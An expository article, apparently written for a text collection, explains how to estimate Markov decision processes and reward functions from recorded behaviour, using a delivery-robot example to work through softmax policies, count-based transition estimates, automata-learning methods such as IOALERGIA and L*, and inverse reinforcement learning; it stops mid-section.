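# Learning Markov decision processes from observed behaviour and using them to infer an agent's goals

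## Decision processes, behaviour and what an observer wants to know

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices in a world that responds partly by chance. Engineers and economists mostly use it to compute the best way to act, given how the world works and what counts as a good outcome. In the inverse problem, an observer records what an agent does and what happens next, then tries to reconstruct the decision problem that would explain the record. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software.

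People often solve informal versions of this problem. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes a woman who is walking down a street when she suddenly pauses, turns and starts running the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, she may have just posted a letter and be off to her next errand, or she may only be moving erratically. Her visible steps are the same in every case. To choose between these explanations, an onlooker needs some account of how wants and beliefs lead to actions. An MDP makes that account precise enough to infer the wants and beliefs from the actions.

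### The parts of the model

An MDP consists of:

- a set of states, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions, the things it can do in each state;
- a transition model p(s'|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s';
- a reward function r(s,a), a number for each state and action, whose total over time the agent acts as if to maximise;
- a discount factor γ, from 0 up to but not including 1, which sets how much a reward one step later counts. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

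"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In practice, this mostly constrains how the modeller describes a state, which must include anything from the past that still matters. For golf, Baker and colleagues include the current hole, the score, the stroke number and the ball's position in the state. An action is a club and a type of shot, the transition model covers the uncertainty about where the ball lands, and every shot has a reward of −1.

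A smaller example is easier to compute with. A delivery robot stands at a junction, and its only choice is between a bridge and a road. The bridge leads to a depot with probability p, which the observer does not know, and otherwise to a ditch worth 0. The road always leads to a market. Including the junction, there are four places. Every run soon ends, so discounting is unnecessary and γ can be 1.

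A policy π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. It is a complete description of how the agent behaves, state by state. Two further quantities measure how good that behaviour is. The value V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows its policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\ \pi\right]$$

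The action value Q(s,a) is the same expectation with the first action fixed in advance:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

Q is the immediate reward plus the average value of the state the action leads to. If the immediate reward is zero for both routes, Q(junction, bridge) is p times the value of being at the depot, because the ditch has zero value, and Q(junction, road) is the value of being at the market.

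An agent that maximised perfectly would compare the two numbers and take the larger. Unless two actions tied exactly, it would take the same action every time it was in the same state, but real agents don't. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain the difficulty this creates for the observer in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, their survey of the economic and machine-learning work on the problem. If the observer's model allows only the best action, it gives the other route probability zero, and it fails the first time the agent takes that route.

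The usual repair is the softmax policy (also called Boltzmann or logit), which takes better actions exponentially more often:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

The temperature σ sets how random the agent's choices are. An action whose Q is higher than another's by σ is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and one whose Q is higher by 3σ is about 20 times as likely. As σ shrinks towards 0, the agent tends towards always choosing an action with the highest Q, and as σ grows without limit, it tends towards choosing uniformly at random.

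The softmax formula does not explain why choices vary, and researchers interpret it in different ways. Economists usually suppose that the agent optimises exactly but sees something the observer does not. For example, the robot might be carrying a parcel addressed to the market. If such private influences add an independent random amount to the reward of each action, and those amounts follow an extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities match the softmax formula exactly. In machine learning, some methods give the agent a bonus for randomness itself, and others treat every departure from the best action as an error. Rawat and Rust doubt that the bonus describes people, who have no obvious reason to care how random their own policy is. The interpretations also differ on whether Q should already allow for the agent's later randomness, as it does in a modified recursion called the soft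 Bellman equation.

### What a record of behaviour contains

A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions. Suppose the observer has 40 trajectories of the robot. The robot takes the bridge in 30 of them and reaches the depot in 24 of those 30. In the other 10, it takes the road. Once at the depot, it always unloads.

How probable is one such run? Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, write the standard answer, which follows directly from the Markov restriction. Start with the probability of the first state, then multiply in two factors for each step, one for the action and one for its result:

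$$P(\tau)=P(s_0)\times\underbrace{\pi(a_0\mid s_0)\,p(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)}_{\text{first step}}\times\underbrace{\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\,p(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)}_{\text{second step}}\times\cdots$$

The robot always starts at the junction, so the first factor is 1. That leaves:

| Run | Times seen | Probability of one such run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bridge, depot, unload | 24 | π(bridge\|junction) × p × π(unload\|depot) |
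| bridge, ditch | 6 | π(bridge\|junction) × (1 − p) |
| road, market | 10 | π(road\|junction) × 1 |

If the runs are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of all 40, and the factors sort themselves into two groups:

$$\underbrace{\pi(\text{bridge}\mid\text{junction})^{30}\,\pi(\text{road}\mid\text{junction})^{10}\,\pi(\text{unload}\mid\text{depot})^{24}}_{\text{the robot's choices}}\;\times\;\underbrace{p^{24}(1-p)^{6}}_{\text{the world's responses}}$$

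In these data, the counts of 30 and 10 reflect the robot, and the counts of 24 and 6 reflect the bridge. A robot with different preferences would change the factors associated with the robot but not p. An observer who only wanted to know how reliable the bridge is could ignore those factors and estimate p from the bridge counts.

The separation is less clean than it looks in the algebra, for two reasons. First, the agent's choices determine which of the world's responses are recorded. A robot that always took the road would leave no evidence about the bridge, and the 40 runs don't show what would happen at the depot if the robot did something other than unload. Herman and colleagues describe this as a general problem with demonstrations, since an expert mostly shows desired behaviour in desired states, which is often too little for learning an accurate transition model. Second, the robot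 presumably chose the bridge with some expectation about where it leads. The record therefore depends on both the actual chance of reaching the depot and the chance the robot expected, and the two may differ.

### Four things the observer may not know

Herman and colleagues list three unknowns: the true transition model, the transition model the agent believes in, and the reward function. The agent's policy depends on the believed model and the reward function, while the true model governs only the recorded outcomes. If p is the robot's true chance of reaching the depot and p_A is the chance it believes it has, then at the junction it compares p_A times the value of the depot with the value of the market. The true p enters this comparison only if the robot's belief is right.

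Many methods assume that the agent's model of its environment is correct, which economists call rational expectations. Baker and colleagues make a similar assumption in their maze experiments, where the simulated agents see the entire maze and cannot be wrong about it. This is reasonable for such a maze, but much less so for a robot crossing a bridge for the first time.

The fourth unknown is the agent's goal. People often use "goal", "reward" and "intention" interchangeably. In the most basic sense that Baker and colleagues use, a goal is a particular state the agent is trying to bring about. They represent it in an MDP by giving the agent a negative reward for every action until it reaches that state. The reward is −1 for a step north, south, east or west, −√2 for a diagonal step, and −1 for standing still, so the agent can't avoid the penalty by waiting. A goal of this kind is thus a special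 case of a reward function.

A reward function can express much more, because it specifies how much each outcome is worth relative to the others. In chess, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. For the robot, the depot could be worth somewhat more than the market, and both more than the ditch. An observer who assumes the depot is the robot's only goal has to treat the ten trips to the market as noise, or as runs on which the robot had some other goal. An observer who assumes graded preferences can treat the market as a decent second-best, which an agent weighing a safe option against a risky one will sometimes choose.

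An intention adds commitment. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, take this idea from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued against reducing intentions to beliefs and desires. He saw an intention as a partial plan that the agent is committed to carrying out. Rao and Georgeff also describe a formal version by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, in which the most stubborn kind of agent keeps its goal until it believes it has achieved it or never can. A robot may like both the depot and the market, but once it has settled on the depot and set off across the bridge, it intends to reach only the depot.

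A plain MDP does not represent commitment, because its policy depends only on the present state. The agent's decisions about what to do could be added to the state, but an observer would not see them. Work on inferring intentions from behaviour therefore tends to use a substitute. In *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), the observer first proposes some desires, meaning outcomes the agent might want, and then attributes an intention wherever the agent is likely enough to fulfil one of them from its present state. An action that fits none of the proposed desires counts as unintentional, though only relative to that list. This notion of intention is weaker than Bratman's because it describes the outcomes the behaviour is likely to reach, without claiming that the agent has resolved to do anything.

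### Why a policy is not yet an explanation

With enough data, an observer can estimate the policy itself by tabulating what the agent does in each state. This requires no assumption that the agent has goals or pursues them well. Rawat and Rust call the result a reduced-form model and compare it to imitation learning, in which a machine copies an expert's choices without inferring their purpose. A reduced-form model can predict very well as long as circumstances stay the same.

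The robot's table records that it takes the bridge three times in four. If the market starts paying double, or someone repairs the bridge and the robot knows it, an observer cannot work out the new frequencies from the table. An observer who had the reward function and the robot's believed transition model could recompute Q under the new conditions and derive the new policy. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Control Processes* (Rust, 1985) argued that inference has to "go deeper" than the pattern of past behaviour, to the objective that produced it, because a change in the objective changes the whole pattern.

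Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied so little that past data can hardly show what a cut would do, so Gillingham and colleagues used the choices Danish car owners made under the high tax to estimate what they want, then computed how they would behave under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, bring in more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

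Unlike predictions from a frequency table, such forecasts assume that the agent pursues its objective more or less competently. They also require the right objective, and many different objectives fit the same policy. For example, a robot that values the depot highly and distrusts the bridge can behave exactly like one that values the depot less and trusts the bridge more.

### Where the inverse problem came from

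Structural econometrics, the branch of economics that estimates preferences and beliefs from choices, took up this problem in a study of bus engine replacement. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. The state was an engine's mileage since its last replacement, and the action each month was to replace it or keep it. From ten years of records on 104 buses, Rust estimated the costs Zurcher seemed to be weighing, including the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down, along with his expectations about future mileage. Rust described this as the "inverse" of the usual problem of computing a good replacement rule. Zurcher was a sensible subject because he had more than 20 years of experience and his job gave him good reasons to get the decision right.

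In machine learning, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the task of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They meant it for teaching machines skills by demonstration and for finding out what a natural system is optimising. Rawat and Rust show that the two traditions, which began independently, have since arrived at nearly the same formulas.

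Plan recognition began without MDPs. In *The plan recognition problem*, Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978) proposed a psychological theory in which people understand one another's actions by inferring the actor's goal and fitting the actions into a plan. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, formulated the task in logic. In Kautz's example, someone gets a gun, and an observer with a complete list of possible plans concludes that the person is going hunting or robbing a bank. If the person then goes to a bank, robbery is the simplest single plan that covers both actions, although a hunter might also stop to cash a cheque. The logic does not make any plan more likely than another at the outset, and Kautz acknowledged that a probabilistic approach could do better on that point.

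## Estimating transitions and states from recorded behaviour

If p is the bridge's true chance of leading to the depot, the delivery robot's 30 crossings, 24 of them successful, contribute a factor of p²⁴(1 − p)⁶ to the probability of its record. The most common estimate of p is the value that maximizes this factor.

### Counting when the states are known

The logarithm of the expression is 24 ln p + 6 ln(1 − p), which peaks where its slope is zero:

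$$\frac{24}{p}=\frac{6}{1-p}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat p=\frac{24}{30}=0.80$$

The same argument works for any number of outcomes. Let N(s,a,s') be the number of times action a in state s led to state s', and N(s,a) the number of times the agent took a in s at all. The observer wants the probabilities that maximise the sum of N(s,a,s') ln p(s'|s,a), given that they must add up to 1. At the maximum, the ratio of count to probability is the same for every outcome, so the probabilities are proportional to the counts:

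$$\hat p(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

This is the maximum-likelihood estimate. It estimates the row of probabilities for each pair of state and action separately, so the observer learns nothing about the road from thirty bridge crossings.

With few data, the estimate can be rash. Had the robot crossed three times and always reached the depot, the formula would give p = 1 and rule out the ditch altogether. A Bayesian observer avoids this by starting from a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over possible rows that has the same effect as having already seen each outcome α times. If there are K possible outcomes, the average of the updated distribution is:

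$$\bar p(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{N(s,a,s')+\alpha}{N(s,a)+\alpha K}$$

Setting α = 1 makes every row equally plausible initially. For the bridge, this gives (24 + 1)/(30 + 2) = 25/32, or 0.78, and three successes out of three would give 4/5 instead of 1. The estimate depends slightly on K. An observer who thought the bridge might lead to any of the four places on the map would use K = 4 and get 25/34, or 0.74.

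How far off might 0.80 be? The standard error of a proportion is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, here 0.073, so a rough 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 0.94. Hoeffding's inequality is more cautious, and it holds for every p and every sample size:

$$P\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^{2}}$$

With 30 crossings, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the estimate is within 0.25 of the truth, with 95% confidence. Because halving the error takes four times the data, the observer needs 738 crossings to get within 0.05 at the same confidence.

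The amount of data needed grows with the number of states and actions. A warehouse with 100 places and 4 actions has 400 rows, one for each pair of place and action. Even if each row had only two possible outcomes, getting all 400 estimates within 0.05 simultaneously would take about 1,940 visits per row, because the 5% risk of failure is shared across all the rows. That totals about 775,000 steps, provided the agent spreads them evenly.

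If an action might lead to any state, each row has 99 free probabilities instead of one. Banerjee, Honnappa and Rao (2022) analysed the counting estimate for this case in *Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains*, using a single long trajectory. They found that with d states and k actions, the number of steps needed grows as d²k if the influence of the past fades quickly. No other estimator can need fewer, up to logarithmic terms. If that influence fades more slowly, their guarantee requires roughly d²k² steps.

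### Actions the agent never takes

These guarantees assume that the agent keeps returning to every state-action pair. Banerjee and colleagues require a fixed bound on the expected time until the next visit, whatever has happened so far. The requirement is hard to avoid, because no estimator can reliably determine the transition probabilities for a pair the agent has never tried.

An agent pursuing a goal doesn't try every action. Suppose the junction has a third exit, a tunnel, that the robot never enters. The maximum-likelihood formula gives 0/0 for its transitions. The probability of the record has no factor for the tunnel, so a tunnel that reaches the depot 1% of the time fits the data as well as one that reaches it 99% of the time. With two possible outcomes, the smoothed formula gives 1/2, which is only the prior and would stay the same however many more times the robot crossed the bridge.

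An agent's occasional mistakes provide little data about very bad actions. Under a softmax policy, the agent takes an action whose value is 10σ below the best one about once for every 22,000 times it takes the best. If the tunnel were that bad, the robot would have to visit the junction about 16 million times to make 738 trips through it. The record therefore has the least data on the actions the agent has most reason to avoid. Avoiding the tunnel can also be evidence, but mainly of what the robot believes about it.

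*Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) proves a general version of this. If two models give the same probability to every history the agent's policy can produce, data from that policy cannot change the odds between them. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds are the prior odds times the ratio of those probabilities, which is always 1.

One example is a freight planner who avoids a shipping lane for one period after each late delivery on it. The records include many shipments on the lane, including many late ones, but they can't show whether lateness carries over into the next period, because the planner never uses the lane right after a late delivery. A single shipment on the lane just after a late delivery would test this.

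The observer can fill such a gap only with something from outside the record, and the simplest option is a better prior. If the tunnel seems comparable to the bridge, the observer can start the tunnel's row at 0.78 instead of 0.50. If they are not in fact alike, the record can't correct the mistake.

Another option is to let many rows share a few parameters. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019), in *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)*, simulate a robot on a grid where the chance of error depends on the terrain it is moving onto. A move onto mud ends up on a neighbouring tile with probability 0.4, while a move onto concrete generally succeeds. The smaller of their two grids has 35 states and 4 moves, or 140 rows. An observer who knew the rule could estimate one error rate for each of the four kinds of terrain, then predict the outcomes of moves the robot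 had never made. Planning researchers take this further with lifted action models, in which one description of an action covers every object it might apply to. The drawback is that if the rule is wrong, for example because the tunnel has the same floor as the road but also floods, the shared rate will be badly wrong even though it looks well supported.

The remaining option is to collect new data by sending the robot, or another like it, through the tunnel. This assumes that the observer can do so and that the tunnel affects both robots in the same way. Murjani and Patel give an algorithm for choosing the experiment. It takes two candidate models and the agent's policy, searches the situations the models can reach together, and returns the nearest one where some action would distinguish the models. On four small test problems, experiments designed this way did no better than acting at random.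 They did better in a family of corridors where the informative action is at the far end, because a random explorer has a probability of only about 1 in 2^d of choosing the right sequence of d actions. With a corridor of length eight and five trajectories, random exploration gave average odds of about 1.15 to 1 between the two models, while the designed experiment gave odds of about 1,000 to 1.

Choosing the most informative next action one step at a time can also fail. In one problem, pulling two levers in the right order reveals the difference, but pulling only one reveals nothing.

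### Inferring the states as well

So far, the observer has known the states, but often the record contains only visible labels, which may leave out part of the state. A camera may show that the robot is at the junction, but not that its battery is low or that the last crossing cracked a plank. An observer can define simplified states by hand, as in policy graphs, or infer the states from traces, which here are sequences of actions and visible labels.

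In automata theory, two histories lead to the same state if every further sequence of actions would have the same outcomes after either one. The learner starts with a set of histories and must decide which to treat as equivalent.

In *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012), Mao, Chen and colleagues estimate states and transitions from recorded behaviour with an algorithm called IOALERGIA. It extends ALERGIA, a 1994 method by Carrasco and Oncina for random sequences that nobody controls, to systems that respond to inputs. IOALERGIA produces a deterministic labelled MDP, in which a state, an action and the next label together allow only one next state. Chance may still decide whether a robot reaches the depot or the ditch, but an observer who knows the previous state and the action can identify the new state from its label.

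A small example shows how the algorithm works. Suppose the robot now drives back to the junction after each delivery and crosses again, always by the bridge. The observer makes 20 recordings, which stop at the ditch or after one or two crossings:

| Trace | Times seen |
| --- | --- |
| junction, bridge, ditch | 3 |
| junction, bridge, depot | 7 |
| junction, bridge, depot, return, junction, bridge, depot | 7 |
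| junction, bridge, depot, return, junction, bridge, ditch | 3 |

IOALERGIA first combines the traces into a tree, in which traces that begin the same way share nodes. The root is the junction, where 20 traces take the bridge, 17 to a depot node and 3 to a ditch node. Ten of the 17 continue to a second junction node, and from there 7 go to another depot node and 3 to another ditch node, which makes six nodes in all. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025), which describes this family of methods for a software library, points out that such a tree allows exactly the observed traces, so this one can't predict a third crossing.

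The algorithm then works outwards from the root, keeping a set of accepted states ("red") and a set of their immediate successors still to be tested ("blue"). The root is red from the start. The depot and the ditch have labels that no red state has, so they become red too. The second junction node has the same label as the root, so IOALERGIA compares what happened next at each. For every action and every label that might follow, it checks whether the two observed frequencies are close enough:

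$$|\hat q_1-\hat q_2|<\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln(2/\varepsilon)}\;\bigl(n_1^{-1/2}+n_2^{-1/2}\bigr)$$

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of times the action occurred at each node, and q̂₁ and q̂₂ are the fractions of those times that the label followed. The bridge led to the depot 17 times out of 20 (0.85) at the root and 7 times out of 10 (0.70) at the second junction node. The depot frequencies therefore differ by 0.15, as do the ditch frequencies. With ε = 0.05 the limit is 0.73, so the nodes pass. IOALERGIA then repeats the test on each pair of matching successors. No trace continues beyond the second depot node, and the algorithm treats missing data as agreement.

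Since every test succeeds, IOALERGIA merges the two junctions. It redirects the "return" edge from the depot back to the root and adds the later counts to the earlier ones. The combined counts for the bridge are 17 + 7 = 24 arrivals at the depot and 3 + 3 = 6 in the ditch, so the estimated probability of reaching the depot is again 24/30 = 0.80. The tree has become a three-state model with a loop, and it can predict any number of crossings.

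The parameter ε limits the risk of keeping apart two nodes that represent the same state, so a smaller ε makes nodes merge more readily and yields a smaller model. Mao and colleagues try a range of values and keep the model with the best Bayesian information criterion, which measures fit minus a penalty for each parameter.

With so few traces, the test is very weak. It would have merged the two junctions even if only 2 of the 10 second crossings had succeeded, and so would have missed that the first crossing had nearly wrecked the bridge. This is the coverage problem again, now affecting the states themselves. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) addresses the same weakness for automata without probabilities. When the inputs cover only part of what is possible, most states remain indistinguishable and simple merging becomes unreliable. Its algorithm therefore requires positive evidence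 for a merger. It scores each pair of states by how many states merging them would eliminate without making the model ambiguous, then merges the highest-scoring pair first and never merges a pair that scores zero.

Merging in a fixed order is also risky because an early mistake affects everything after it. Searching for the exact best automaton is impractical because the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. *PAC learning PDFA from data streams* (2026) presents a compromise for probabilistic automata, a method that reads traces as they arrive, stores compressed summaries of them, and can correct mistakes from earlier rounds.

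Given unlimited data, IOALERGIA does find the right answer. Mao and colleagues state that it recovers the true structure, up to differences that no behaviour could reveal, and that its probabilities converge to the true ones. There are several conditions:

- The system really is a deterministic labelled MDP.
- The recordings are independent, start from the same state, and have no maximum length. Their lengths don't depend on what happens in them.
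- Whoever chooses the actions keeps choosing every one of them.
- The value of ε depends on the amount of data, a condition that Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models*, spell out.

An agent can visit every state without producing records that help choose between two models. Murjani and Patel give the example of a maze with two actions, waiting and running to the end. Waiting shows "left" or "right" at random. Running shows the side that appeared first, according to the model with memory, or a random side, according to the other model. An agent that always waits passes through every state of the model with memory, but it would have to run for its records to favour either model.

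### Tests on a slot machine

Mao and colleagues tested IOALERGIA on a simulated slot machine with three reels. The player chooses which reel to spin, chance picks the symbol, and the final combination determines the prize. They generated the data from a known model by choosing actions at random.

The true model of the four-spin game has 437 states. IOALERGIA learned a model with 436 states from 5,832 recorded plays, containing 160,000 symbols, and one with 437 states from 23,246 plays. The true model of the ten-spin game has 1,727 states. The algorithm learned a model with the same number from 72,250 plays, after reducing a tree of almost 483,000 nodes. As the data grew, the learned models came close to the true ones on the chances of winning each prize, the best achievable winnings and the best reel to spin next.

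This was a fairly easy test of finding states, because each label showed all three reels and the number of spins so far, which was nearly enough to identify the state.

Mao and colleagues then deliberately broke the determinism condition. They put two kinds of bar symbol on the middle reel, which looked identical but had different effects on the odds for the other reels. The four-spin game now had 510 true states, but IOALERGIA again found 437 because the labels did not distinguish the two bars. The learned models still gave accurate overall chances of winning prizes, but their predictions from particular positions were inaccurate. With bars on the first two reels and the third still to spin, the highest true chance of a third bar is 0.30, but in the learned models it was between 0.03 and 0.07.

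The published odds for the reels explain part of this gap. The chance of a third bar is 0.30 with one kind of bar in the middle and 0.05 with the other. If the player spun the first reel before the second, the unfavourable kind is nine times as likely as the favourable one. Someone who did not distinguish the two kinds should then expect 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.075, close to the four-spin model's 0.071. The models for longer games gave between 0.03 and 0.05, which is too low even for the unfavourable bar, so they must contain another error.

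An observer could easily miss such a failure because the learned model is accurate on average and has a plausible number of states. The model goes wrong only when someone uses it to predict what follows from a given position, which is necessary for inferring goals.

### Learning by asking

IOALERGIA is passive and works with whatever traces it receives, whereas an active learner chooses its own experiments. Most active methods descend from L\*, which Angluin published in 1987 for automata without probabilities. In L\*, the learner asks a teacher whether particular strings belong to an unknown language, builds a hypothesis, then asks whether the hypothesis is correct. If it isn't, the teacher supplies a counterexample.

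Tappler and colleagues adapted L\* to deterministic labelled MDPs. In their idealised version, the learner can query the exact probabilities of the outputs that follow any sequence of inputs. It records these in a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation. For example, pressing the button on a faulty coffee machine does nothing before a coin is inserted. After a coin, the button produces coffee with probability 0.8 and resets the machine with probability 0.2. The histories with and without the coin have different entries in the "button" column, so they must lead to different states.

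The learner adds a new state to the table when extending a known history by one step produces a row that matches no existing state. It adds a column when two histories have matching rows but the same next step leads to different rows, so that the new column separates them. Once neither happens, it builds a model and checks whether it is correct. Every counterexample forces at least one extra state, so for a finite system the process must eventually end, producing the smallest correct model.

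Because no real teacher knows the exact probabilities, the practical version estimates them from repeated trials. It only needs to be able to reset the system, perform an input and see the output. It directs new trials towards histories it has rarely seen, and searches for counterexamples by testing. Unlike IOALERGIA, it makes any action with too few trials lead to a special state called "chaos", then keeps sampling to remove that state. With unlimited sampling, this version also converges to the true model.

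Tappler and colleagues compared the two algorithms on four simulated systems, giving each about the same number of observed outputs. The distance in the table measures how differently the learned and true models behave, with 0 for identical behaviour:

| System | Outputs observed | True states | States found by L\* | States found by IOALERGIA | Distance, L\* | Distance, IOALERGIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
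| Smaller grid | 3.1 million | 35 | 35 | 21 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Larger grid | 3.7 million | 72 | 72 | 31 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Consensus protocol | 0.54 million | 272 | 163 | 94 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Slot machine, short run | 4.8 million | 109 | 109 | 86 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Slot machine, long run | 24.3 million | 109 | 109 | 97 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

IOALERGIA's errors on the grids are large enough to ruin a plan. On the smaller grid, a robot that moves optimally reaches its goal within 11 steps with probability 0.96. The L\* model gives 0.97 and the IOALERGIA model 0.23. The only visible label on these grids is the terrain, a wall or the goal, so many places look the same, and IOALERGIA merges too many of them. The slot machine is also harder to learn than the one in the earlier study, because the learner must separate states by small changes in probability from round to round.

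Better data alone don't explain the advantage of L\*. Tappler and colleagues found that IOALERGIA learned less accurate models overall from the traces L\* had collected than from random inputs. However, L\* missed 109 of the 272 states of the consensus protocol, many of which a short test almost never reaches. It also took five hours on the long slot-machine run, while IOALERGIA took under nine minutes, although collecting the traces from a real machine would probably take longer than either.

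### Where natural behaviour breaks the assumptions

An observer of a person, an animal or someone else's robot usually can't reset it or choose its actions, which rules out L\* and leaves passive learning from fixed traces. According to *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025), researchers study passive learning less often because it is harder, although it has more practical value where interaction is limited.

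The data for IOALERGIA in these experiments came from random inputs. Its guarantee requires an agent to keep trying every action, but a purposeful agent either doesn't do so or, if it follows a softmax policy, tries some actions so rarely that the guarantee is of little use. Mao and colleagues also let their random player attempt unavailable actions, and the resulting error messages helped the algorithm tell states apart. People seldom attempt actions they know are unavailable, so records of their behaviour would contain few such messages.

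Deterministic labelling is also a strong assumption outside a laboratory. Muškardin and colleagues describe a drinks machine that beeps after each coin and has a hidden setting for tea or coffee. In one version, the first coin sets it to tea with probability 0.2. Each further coin keeps a tea setting with probability 0.2 and never changes a coffee setting. The chance of tea is therefore 0.04 after two coins, 0.008 after three, and smaller after each further coin. A deterministic model needs a separate state for each of these values, so it needs infinitely many states, although the machine has only a handful. In practice, the learned model is a finite approximation. Muškardin and colleagues use it as a memory aid for a robot or program learning to act, which tracks its current state in the model and uses that state alongside its observations. This is a less demanding use of the model than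 explaining someone else's behaviour.

Both algorithms also need to know which action the agent took. Planning researchers have studied the opposite case, where the actions are recorded but some or all of the states are hidden. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (2026) presents a method that learns from such traces without assuming that any two hidden states are the same. If the observer knows that some states are the same, such as the initial states of two traces, the method can use that too.

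Recordings of natural behaviour often leave out the actions. A video shows where someone went, but not what they were trying to do. The observer can still count moves from place to place. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) proves that the chain built from the states and moves in a trace is the unique best fit to it, apart from parts the process could never reach. Such a chain has no actions, so it mixes the agent's choices with the world's responses. For the original 40 runs, it gives the robot a 0.60 chance of going from the junction to the depot, 0.25 to the market and 0.15 to the ditch. Those figures fit a robot that chose the road ten times just as well as one that headed for the bridge every time and ended up at the market by accident in a quarter of its runs.

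## Recovering rewards when the transition model is known

If the observer and the robot both believe that the bridge has a 0.80 chance of leading to the depot, only the rewards are unknown. u(depot) and u(market) denote what arriving at each place is worth to the robot, and the ditch stays at 0.

### Rewards that would make a policy optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. In the simplest version the reward R(s) depends only on the state, and the agent takes the same action a₁ everywhere. (Relabelling the actions in each state makes this true of any deterministic policy.) The agent collects R(s) whatever it does next, so its actions differ only in where they lead. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from this observation: a₁ is optimal if the average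 value of the next state is at least as high under a₁ as under any other action. Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a. The values under the policy are V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R, and the condition becomes:

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)\,(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every other action }a$$

This gives one inequality for each alternative action in each state. For a robot that always took the bridge, the only relevant one is 0.8 u(depot) ≥ u(market).

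A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the inequality. If R = 0, the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0 whatever the transition probabilities are. Every policy is then optimal, because the agent can't do better by acting differently.

Ng and Russell therefore added a preference among the rewards that pass. Their linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly, looks for the reward that makes a₁ beat the next-best action by the widest total margin, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards:

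$$\max_R\;\sum_s \min_{a\ne a_1}\big[(P_{a_1}(s)-P_a(s))V\big]\;-\;\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|$$

The rewards must still satisfy the optimality condition, and none may exceed a chosen limit in absolute value. P_a(s) is the row of P_a for state s. At the junction, with a limit of 1, the programme maximises 0.8 u(depot) − u(market) − λ(|u(depot)| + |u(market)|). For λ below 0.8, it returns 1 for the depot and −1 for the market. For λ between 0.8 and 1, it returns 0 and −1, as if the robot were indifferent to the depot and disliked the market. For λ above 1, it returns 0 for both. The robot's behaviour is the same in all three cases, so the inferred rewards differ only because the observer chose a different penalty λ.

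This approach does worse on the actual record, in which the robot took the road ten times. If both routes are optimal, they must have equal value, so 0.8 u(depot) = u(market). With u(market) = 1, that gives u(depot) = 1.25. The result would be the same if the robot had taken the road once or 39 times, because the calculation doesn't use the counts.

### Fitting rewards to imperfect choices

A softmax policy makes use of the counts. It needs action values that allow for the agent's later choices being random too, and the soft Bellman equation supplies them:

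$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_{a}\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$$

The ordinary Bellman equation for a perfect maximiser has the largest Q in place of the logarithm. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that with σ = 1 the logarithm exceeds the largest Q by at most the log of the number of actions. The note also shows that the equation with the logarithm can be solved by starting from any guess and recomputing Q repeatedly. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.95 about 90 rounds reduce it to 1%. The policy is then π(a|s) = exp{(Q(s,a) − V(s))/σ}, which is the softmax formula again.

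With the transition probabilities fixed, only the robot's choices bear on the rewards. If θ stands for the unknown reward parameters, the observer looks for the θ that maximises the log-likelihood:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

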